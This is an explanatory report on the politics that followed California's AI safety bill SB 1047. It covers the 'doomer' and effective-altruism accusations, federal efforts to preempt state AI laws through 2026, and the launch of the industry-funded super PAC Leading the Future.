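Andreessen had allies online. A few pseudonymous writers on Twitter had launched effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a 2022 newsletter. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists rank advanced AI among the worst dangers to humanity. The best-known accelerationist, former Google quantum computing engineer Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". By the end of 2023, Fortune (2023) reported, Andreessen and Garry Tan of Y Combinator had added "e/acc" to their X profiles, and people in the movement were calling anyone who wanted to slow AI down a "decel". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* described accelerationists as unsure what they supported but clear about what they opposed, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism.

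Andreessen and Tan had both taken sides in public before SB 1047 was introduced. The following summer, the two firms they led ran the startup campaign against the bill.

The two insults, "doomer" and "effective altruist", merged during the crisis in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen reposted a thread in which another founder told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt". Verdon's account replied that nobody would trust "EAs and Doomers" again, and advised companies to choose accelerationists for their boards. The board said publicly that it dismissed Altman because he had not been candid with it.

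Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described this as an organization with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic "covertly wielding influence". Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* also highlighted Politico's findings, which covered Britain as well as the United States.

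Later coverage gave dollar amounts for part of this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that the Horizon Institute, a nonprofit that places fellows in government, got its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The institute received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife also run. All of this was at least largely true, and Politico had reported the main points four months before Wiener introduced the bill.

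### Opponents apply the label to the bill

SB 1047 gave people who already held these views a specific law, sponsor and donor to criticize. Goldman reported in July 2024 that when Tan was shown a list of groups that supported the bill and had ties to effective altruism, he wrote, "EA just doing EA things."

Dean Ball made the longest version of the case that August in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published in the technology publication Pirate Wires. After ChatGPT appeared, he wrote, "doomers" from the effective altruist community led almost all the groups doing AI policy work, and legislators listened to them because nobody else had turned up. He thought Schumer's forums, which brought together more than 150 people, then exposed Congress to other views. Sacramento had no such process, and Wiener turned to the Center for AI Safety, which by then had received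 nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy.

Brian Chau, whose newsletter had been among the first to attack the bill, made a similar argument in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. He named Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers of the AI safety movement, and said it had hundreds of millions of dollars and wanted to pause AI research. He quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill. Stanley also asked for a narrower bill aimed at near-term harms.

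Trade groups mostly compared the bill to science fiction and did not bring up the donors. When the Assembly passed the bill, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress said that it had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world" (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). The group, which calls itself centre-left, was making much the same complaint as House Democrats were about hypothetical existential risks, and both made it without calling anyone a "doomer".

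Ball complained that Wiener, in turn, had reduced the opposition to the "loudest voices" and a few billionaire accelerationists. That was no fairer to the academics and open-source developers who disliked the bill than "doomer" was to its supporters.

### Which accusations had evidence behind them?

The claim about funding was the best supported, since Open Philanthropy did fund the Center for AI Safety. Ball also tried to show that effective altruists had influenced Wiener for years, but his evidence was thin. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more housing, a cause Wiener championed, including $500,000 to one that sponsored one of his housing bills. These grants show that Wiener and the funder agreed about housing, but not that he took direction on AI. Not all of the bill's sponsors came from the AI safety movement. Opponents who traced the money behind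 the bill also rarely mentioned the investments their own side had at stake.

Ball had a stronger point about personal interest. While working on SB 1047, Hendrycks had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services if the bill passed. After Pirate Wires covered it, he announced that he would divest. That was a real conflict of interest for one important person, but Andreessen had much less evidence for his claim about a whole profession "paid to be doomers". Alan Jacobs, an essayist who annotated Andreessen's 2023 text, followed one of its links and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

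The evidence is mixed on whether SB 1047 and its backers were extreme. The Center for AI Safety had said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Ball noted that the center had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold a thousand times lower than the bill's. Opponents therefore had reason to think that the sponsors wanted more than the bill contained. But Ball also listed proposals by organizations that had no part in the bill, such as one to make it a felony to release fairly small open models, and SB 1047 itself would not have paused AI research.

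Late in the fight, Chau's newsletter, From the New World, also accused effective altruists of concealment, arguing that they had stopped talking about extinction and begun presenting SB 1047 as a bill about bioterrorism. It quoted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, as saying that many people at other organizations privately agreed with it but expressed their views more mildly in public. The accusation is probably partly true, since advocates do choose the arguments that work. But it is useless for judging the bill, because any moderate argument then counts as proof of a hidden extreme one, and nothing a supporter could say would count against the accusation.

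None of this shows whether the rules were good. The objections about liability and open models would be just as strong if every sponsor had been a volunteer and Hendrycks had never founded a company.

### The White House and Anthropic

By early 2025 senior officials were using the same arguments. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit in February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made the bootlegger argument, suggesting that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

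On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied on X to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

Amodei rejected the accusation a week later and presented Anthropic's position as close to Vance's hopes for beneficial AI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman defended the company. His defence is some evidence against the idea that the fight over SB 1047 settled who belonged to each camp, since supporters of the bill believed he had lobbied against it in 2024.

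Sacks was wrong that Anthropic was "principally" responsible, at least for California. Anthropic came to favor SB 1047 late and cautiously, and the bill was one of about thirty on AI before the legislature that summer. Ball himself attributed California's activity to its legislators seeing themselves as the country's technology regulators, an explanation that gives Anthropic little role.

The accusation of self-interest is harder to judge. Lawyers for a16z said of SB 1047 that big companies can absorb legal costs more easily than startups. That applies to Anthropic too, and Anthropic has since helped to fund Public First. But laws on frontier models typically exempt small developers, which makes them a poor tool for keeping startups out, and Anthropic would have had to obey them too. A company might well support such a bill either because it sincerely feared the technology or because it wanted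 to hobble its competitors, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Suspicion about hidden backers also led to a dispute that became public the same week. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53. Calvin had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's policy arm. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI had served subpoenas on both Encode and Calvin personally in early August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature. Calvin said he had stayed silent until Newsom signed the bill to avoid distracting from it.

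OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a for-profit company. According to *OpenAI #15*, a post by thezvi that takes Calvin's side, the subpoenas sought documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode and communications between Musk, Encode and Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that no such documents existed. In posts quoted by The Decoder, he said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to imply that Musk was behind all its critics. He also alleged that OpenAI had asked Newsom to gut SB 53 by removing its requirements for companies that worked with the federal government on evaluating AI.

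Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied trying to intimidate anyone and said the subpoenas were a routine part of preserving evidence for the Musk case. Encode had publicly criticized the for-profit plan, so OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk was involved. That doesn't explain very well why it also needed to serve an individual subpoena on a lawyer at a group with three full-time employees. But aggressive lawyers do this sort of thing even when no bill is at stake, and the public record does not show whether SB 53 influenced the decision.

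The episode is a poor example of the "doomer" label, because OpenAI suspected a commercial rival rather than effective altruists. But OpenAI and the campaign against SB 1047 both assumed that small safety groups must be acting for someone richer.

### The label in 2026

In spring 2026 the Trump administration began to adopt some of the safety measures it had mocked. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a national security risk. They discussed a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. The office in charge of the reviews was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in June 2025. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that the "doomer industrial complex" now included federal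 agencies.

This most weakened the complaint that the risks were science fiction. SB 1047 had named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its harms, and in 2026 the White House cited security concerns in opposing Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. But officials still disagreed with safety advocates about state law, and were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills. They were also still defending in court their decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

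In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace at the frontier of AI development, and Altman agreed. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to dismiss as fringe activists living on grants. The accusation of regulatory capture is much more plausible, since Andreessen's "bootleggers" were chief executives from the start, and a company that is ahead can gain from a rule that slows everyone down. Skeptics can check whether the proposals would bind the leading companies more tightly than their smaller competitors.

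### Did the bill create the label or spread it?

The "doomer" label predates SB 1047. Andreessen had made nearly every accusation associated with it by June 2023, including those about a cult, donors and regulatory capture, and the press had linked effective altruist money to AI policy by October. The bill also did not start the turn against AI safety in Washington. The economist Tyler Cowen declared that "AI safety is dead" after Schumer's group published its plan for AI in May 2024, when the public fight over the bill had barely begun.

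The best evidence that SB 1047 helped spread the label comes from Chau, who wrote during the fight that academics and industry had had "little reason to engage in legislative outreach" before the bill. He was wrong about the largest firms and investors, who had attended Schumer's forums the previous autumn, but probably right about many of the academics, open-source programmers and founders who wrote their first letter to a politician in 2024. The bill gave them a reason to care who funded the Center for AI Safety. It also narrowed the meaning of "doomer" to a particular network of safety groups with named donors. In Andreessen's 2023 essay, the word had covered people worried about jobs and hate speech.

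SB 1047's link to the White House is weaker. Vance's remarks in Paris and Sacks's attack on Anthropic both followed the 2023 argument closely, and the reported passages do not mention the bill. Sacks's phrase "state regulatory frenzy" is the closest to a reference, but by October 2025 Newsom had signed SB 53, and Sacks could have meant that or other recent laws. Investors used this vocabulary before SB 1047, and some of them, or people close to them, joined the government after the 2024 election. They would very likely have brought it with them even if Wiener had never introduced the bill.

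## Did SB 1047 lead to the federal push to block state AI laws?

### Thierer's proposal

The call for Congress to override state AI laws is slightly older than SB 1047. Adam Thierer, the R Street analyst who posted his coalition's veto letter online, made it in January 2024, about two weeks before Wiener introduced the bill. He criticized several state and local measures in R Street Institute's *State and local meddling threatens to undermine the AI revolution*, a column for The Hill. They included a New York proposal to penalize employers whose software displaced workers, New York City's fairness audits for hiring algorithms, and California bills on hiring software and on state standards for AI services. He did not mention SB 1047, although Wiener had published an outline of it four months earlier. Thierer wrote on 22 January, in Technology Liberation Front's *We Need Federal Preemption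 of State & Local AI Regulation* (2024), that as far as he could tell, no AI bill in Congress would preempt most of these state rules.

In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, an R Street Institute post from 29 May 2024, Thierer proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" with no new general-purpose AI regulator, no licensing scheme and no open-ended liability for algorithms. Congress would also preempt state and local laws that interfered with a national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI. His models were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a temporary ban on certain internet taxes that Congress later made permanent, and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from burdening commercial human spaceflight.

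Thierer did not name SB 1047 in the post, but he clearly meant it when he wrote that California was "rapidly advancing a major bill" to restrict frontier models and create a new bureaucracy. California's Senate had passed the bill eight days earlier. But he put Colorado's AI law first, which Governor Jared Polis had signed on 17 May while warning that a patchwork of similar laws could deter competition. He also complained more broadly about more than 700 federal and state proposals. Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, presented the moratorium proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June. He cited only his January column for the request that the moratorium preempt state rules.

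Another free-market writer relied on SB 1047 much more heavily. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, The Washington Times (2024) published an article by James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, arguing that Congress should preempt state AI laws. Erwin opened with SB 1047 as his first reason and gave a new Illinois law on AI in hiring as his second. He argued that Congress could claim sole authority over AI development and then choose not to regulate it, which is close to what House Republicans attempted eight months later. His article is good evidence that the fight itself produced calls for preemption, because he wrote it before the outcome was known.

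In R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, Thierer celebrated the veto but did not repeat his call for a moratorium. He objected that SB 1047 would have bound companies outside California, and predicted the debate over frontier models would move to Washington while other states copied Colorado. In *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA’s SB1047*, the Pelican Institute, another free-market group, called the veto "a small victory in a larger war" against a patchwork of state laws.

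The idea then reached Congress through a bipartisan House task force on AI, whose report of 17 December 2024 covered preemption as one of its 15 subjects, according to Baker McKenzie's *Bipartisan House Task Force on AI releases report with AI innovation principles*. Adam Thierer's main complaint was that the task force had not adequately addressed the patchwork of state laws (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024, *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report*). Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, thought preemption may have first gained traction with this report, according to Garrison Lovely's June 2025 article in Obsolete, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The task force had paired preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte of California,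 told a conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for advice on an "AI Action Plan". More than 8,700 comments had arrived by 18 March, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Van Beek thought preemption gained its real momentum during this consultation, because several of the largest companies asked for it outright.

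TechNet, a trade association that had opposed SB 1047 and whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, made the narrowest request. It asked the federal government to freeze only state laws on developing frontier models until national standards were in place (TechNet, 2025). States could still have addressed high-risk consumer uses of AI where existing rules left a clear gap.

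OpenAI proposed that companies receive relief from state rules "that focus on frontier model security", as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules*, in exchange for working voluntarily with the federal government. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's global affairs chief, submitted the plan on 13 March. He argued that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws", as Fortune (2025) reported.

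Obsolete compared these with the other large submissions:

| Organization | What it asked for | State laws affected |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | A moratorium until national standards exist | Laws on developing frontier models |
| OpenAI | Preemption for companies that cooperate voluntarily | Laws on frontier model security |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law that preempts state restrictions | Laws on model development, with no stated size limit |
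| Google | Preemption with a national framework for frontier models | Unclear, though the framework concerns frontier models |
| Meta | Preemption of laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | Potentially any AI law the administration disliked |
| Amazon | No explicit request, but a complaint about a growing patchwork | None specified |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | No mention of preemption | None |

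The passages quoted from these requests don't mention SB 1047. TechNet's stated reason was that state legislators had introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, with conflicting definitions and disclosure rules. But most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models, so a moratorium on frontier laws would have done little about the conflicting rules TechNet described, though it would have stopped another SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had fought that bill a few months earlier, and all three now asked for protection that would cover laws like it. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is the best sign that SB 1047 influenced what the industry wanted from the federal government.

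A more direct link appeared on 3 April. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House Energy and Commerce Committee working group that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, which he called "ripe for preemption or a moratorium", and he warned that legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts had introduced similar bills. He also asked the committee to consider covering algorithmic discrimination laws such as Colorado's.

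The committee may not have needed persuading. In his letter, Thierer quoted its chairman, Brett Guthrie, who had said the week before that America should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates". The following month, Guthrie's committee put the moratorium into its part of the Republican budget bill. The letter shows that Thierer gave the committee SB 1047 as a reason to preempt state law, but it does not show that members or staff acted for that reason.

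### The ten-year moratorium

The House provision, Section 43201 of the "One Big Beautiful Bill", was far broader than TechNet had requested. It would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). Automated decision systems can include software that screens job applicants or sets rents. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably have preempted.

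The House also offered no federal rules in exchange. When Congress preempted state rules on trucking and food labelling in the 1990s, it replaced them with national ones. Thierer's tax precedent comes closer to preemption without replacement, though it covered only certain taxes. The House passed the budget bill in May 2025 by a single vote. R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* credits Thierer with proposing a moratorium the year before. In his House testimony, Thierer said that American companies risked being squeezed between European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local ones.

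The ban was harder to get through the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, each provision in such a bill must mainly concern the budget, and a ban on state AI laws has no obvious budgetary purpose. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His version added $500 million to BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband in poorly served areas, and required states that wanted a share to agree to pause their AI laws.

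The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this, which surprised lobbyists and some senators. She reopened the question a few days later, and the sponsors then clarified that a state would put its share of the existing $42.5 billion broadband fund at risk only if it took some of the new money.

This design was poorly suited to stopping another SB 1047. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the broadband fund, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent. Poor, rural states, which were also less inclined to regulate AI, had the strongest reason to accept the deal. California and New York could have turned down the new money and kept writing laws for frontier models. Senate procedure explains much of the design, so it doesn't prove that the sponsors were indifferent to California, but by late June the measure could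 no longer reliably stop California from passing such laws.

### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the moratorium would override state protections for children and for artists whose voices or faces AI systems imitate. In the last days before the vote, the sponsors shortened the moratorium to five years and tried to exempt those protections. But they required that exempted laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI thought this condition would lead to litigation and might leave the laws unprotected.

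Blackburn then led the effort to remove the provision. She said it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Schneier 2025, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*). The Senate struck the provision from the budget bill early on 1 July 2025.

By then much of the Republican Party opposed it:

- **Senators:** Blackburn had written to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to take the provision out, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul reportedly signed the letter. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns.
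- **House members:** Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would vote against the whole budget bill if it came back with the moratorium in it. The House Freedom Caucus also opposed it.
- **State officials:** Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general objected. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida criticized it and pointed to child-safety rules he had signed. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that it would nullify laws on explicit deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and automated phone calls.

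Opponents needed only four Republicans if every Democrat joined them, so the moratorium was in serious danger before the compromise fell apart. The 99–1 vote to remove it mostly reflects what happened after that, when senators who had been prepared to pass it with the budget voted to take it out. R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* later said the moratorium "narrowly failed", which is a reasonable description of the week before the vote, though an odd one of the vote itself.

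Few of the Republican objections concerned frontier models, although Greene mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Most were about children, artists, Big Tech or states' rights. TechNet's version would have left in place most of the laws these critics wanted to protect, and might have split the opposition.

Some critics disputed the "patchwork" argument itself. Lovely asked the moratorium's defenders for state AI laws that couldn't be obeyed without breaking another state's. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, replied that states had used 57 definitions of AI, which is inconvenient but doesn't make the laws contradictory. Schneier pointed out that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local regulation. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, later gave a better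 example, citing online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. But those laws concern online services in general, not the training of frontier models.

Lovely's two anonymous informants, both on the opposing side, disagreed about who wanted such a broad provision. A tech lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz and not from the largest companies, who wanted the same thing but thought asking for it would look greedy. A political consultant said technology companies facing bills in several states had begun it as a coordinated "tactic" to make legislators elsewhere hesitate. Neither attributed it to SB 1047. The lobbyist's account does trace the moratorium to the bill's loudest opponent, but the firm was defending open models in Washington before the uproar over SB 1047, so this is weak evidence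 that the bill led to the moratorium.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Shortly before Thanksgiving, President Trump called on social media for a single federal AI standard, and Republicans looked for a way to attach one to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht, a policy writer who favoured a compromise, counted at least three initiatives in Congress and noted that Leading the Future was spending $10 million on the push. He read the leak of a draft executive order against state AI laws as an attempt to frighten Congress into writing a law.

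By 4 December 2025, federal preemption of state AI laws looked increasingly unlikely to pass, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025), and Congress left it out of the defence bill. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

The order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the broadband programme's non-deployment funds (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This revived Cruz's financial pressure without requiring a vote.

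An executive order tells federal agencies what to do but does not repeal state laws, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out within days. To defeat a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. One possible argument is that the state is regulating commerce beyond its borders, an objection that Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers and Thierer had both raised against SB 1047.

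### Lawsuits, letters and bills in 2026

In 2026, the administration objected to state rules on frontier AI as well as other kinds of state AI laws. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Republican-controlled Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill, written by state representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. It would have required the largest of them to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

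The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, in court. No judge ruled on either suit, because Colorado's legislators rewrote the law first. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted, but no precedent to use against other states.

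Industry opposition did not always stop state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and asked for a veto in May.

Meanwhile the White House tried to persuade Congress to legislate. It called for a "minimally burdensome" standard in the national framework it published on 20 March, arguing that the spread of state AI laws was creating barriers to innovation, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

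On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption applied to laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so it was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the sponsors also proposed to write existing federal AI programmes into law. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against a three-year freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck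 down.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. EPIC responded that the commission has no power to preempt state law. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from adding substantive duties for AI developers in three areas, which Broadband Breakfast lists as risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

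SB 1047 would have imposed duties in all three. The overlap shows that by mid-2026, the leading preemption proposal had returned to roughly what TechNet and OpenAI had asked for in March 2025. It does not show that Obernolte was still thinking about the 2024 bill, since later state bills on frontier models contain similar duties. Section 9(b) exempts state purchasing, protections for minors, laws of general application and rules on companies that use AI, which addresses many of the objections that defeated the moratorium.

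Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Floor preemption is close to the opposite of what companies had wanted, because California could still go further than Congress.

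Positions were closer at a panel in Washington on 1 December than they had been in 2025. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Schruers said "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for a harmonized national approach. Fiefia, who plans to reintroduce his bill, opposed a broad override and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought states should keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud while the federal government handled catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, Congress would be responsible for legislation like SB 1047.

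### What is in force in December 2026

No federal statute preempts state AI laws in general, and by the end of November no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result of the task force's work or the Federal Trade Commission's theory. These laws therefore remain enforceable unless the states themselves have changed them.

| Measure | Status | Effect on state laws now |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | None |
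| Executive Order 14365 | Signed 11 December 2025 | The Justice Department can sue, and states with "onerous" laws can lose some broadband money |
| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | None |
| Federal Trade Commission statement | Proposed, with comments sought in July 2026 | None unless the commission adopts it, and its legal force would be open to dispute |
| Colorado lawsuits | Overtaken by the state's new law | No ruling for other states to follow |
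| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, with a rewrite under way | None unless Congress passes it |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

### How much of this goes back to SB 1047?

Lovely wrote that SB 1047 was "likely a major inspiration for the preemption push", but he cited no document. The available documents only partly support him. Erwin's article and Thierer's April letter show that advocates used SB 1047 to argue for preemption, first during the fight over the bill and then before the committee responsible for the moratorium. The March requests from TechNet, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz fit the same pattern, since the three mainly sought relief from the kind of regulation SB 1047 had proposed.

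The moratorium is much harder to trace to SB 1047. Its scope included hiring software, deepfakes and rent-setting algorithms, and a Congress worried mainly about SB 1047 could have copied TechNet's sentence. Thierer had asked for preemption before the bill existed and gave Colorado at least as much attention afterwards. In 2025 he described the problem as more than 1,000 pending measures (*Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*), and he and Kevin Frazier later blamed California, Colorado, Illinois and New York together in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. California did have a special place in this argument. Thierer testified at a House hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). But California had produced dozens of AI bills, so a complaint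 about the state was not necessarily a complaint about SB 1047.

Without SB 1047, House Republicans would probably still have tried a broad moratorium in 2025. They had Thierer's proposal, Colorado's law, a sympathetic president and a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. But the industry might not have taken a particular interest in frontier models. That interest is barely visible in the 2025 text but plain in the FRONTIER Act. By then, though, the successors to SB 1047 had given companies a more immediate reason to want the act.

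Leicht claimed instead that the SB 1047 debate brought together an unlikely opposition which then "stuck together". The venture capitalists, Meta and the free-market think tanks did, but the Democrats, who had given the campaign against SB 1047 much of its respectability, did not. Pelosi and eight House Democrats from California had helped to defeat Wiener's bill, but at most one Democratic senator voted to keep the moratorium. Lovely's consultant thought that the industry had made it harder for national Democrats to oppose any state AI regulation. The consultant said that supporters of the RAISE Act had feared that New York's senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, might press the governor to veto it, but neither had taken a position when Lovely wrote.

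## Who built the super PACs, and what did they achieve by the 2026 midterms?

On 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale launched the super PAC Leading the Future, with more than $100 million promised. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. OpenAI was not a founder, and Brockman later said he gave the money in a personal capacity.

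### How Leading the Future works

Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt, a Republican, was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto has worked for two New York Democrats, Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. The main super PAC funds two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run "issue ads" without disclosing its donors (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). In late 2025, Build American AI ran the $10 million campaign for a single national AI rule, according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*.

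The network has an arm for each party, so it can make opposite appeals. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, noted that an early television-style ad for Gober alluded to AI only by mentioning American technology investment and the race with China.

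The founders' stated reasons were broad. In a joint statement, Moffatt and Vlasto described a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of regulation, and called their network the "counterforce". In its launch press release, the group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned of "ceding the future of AI". The group said on its website that it wanted "enduring infrastructure" as well as short-term wins, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

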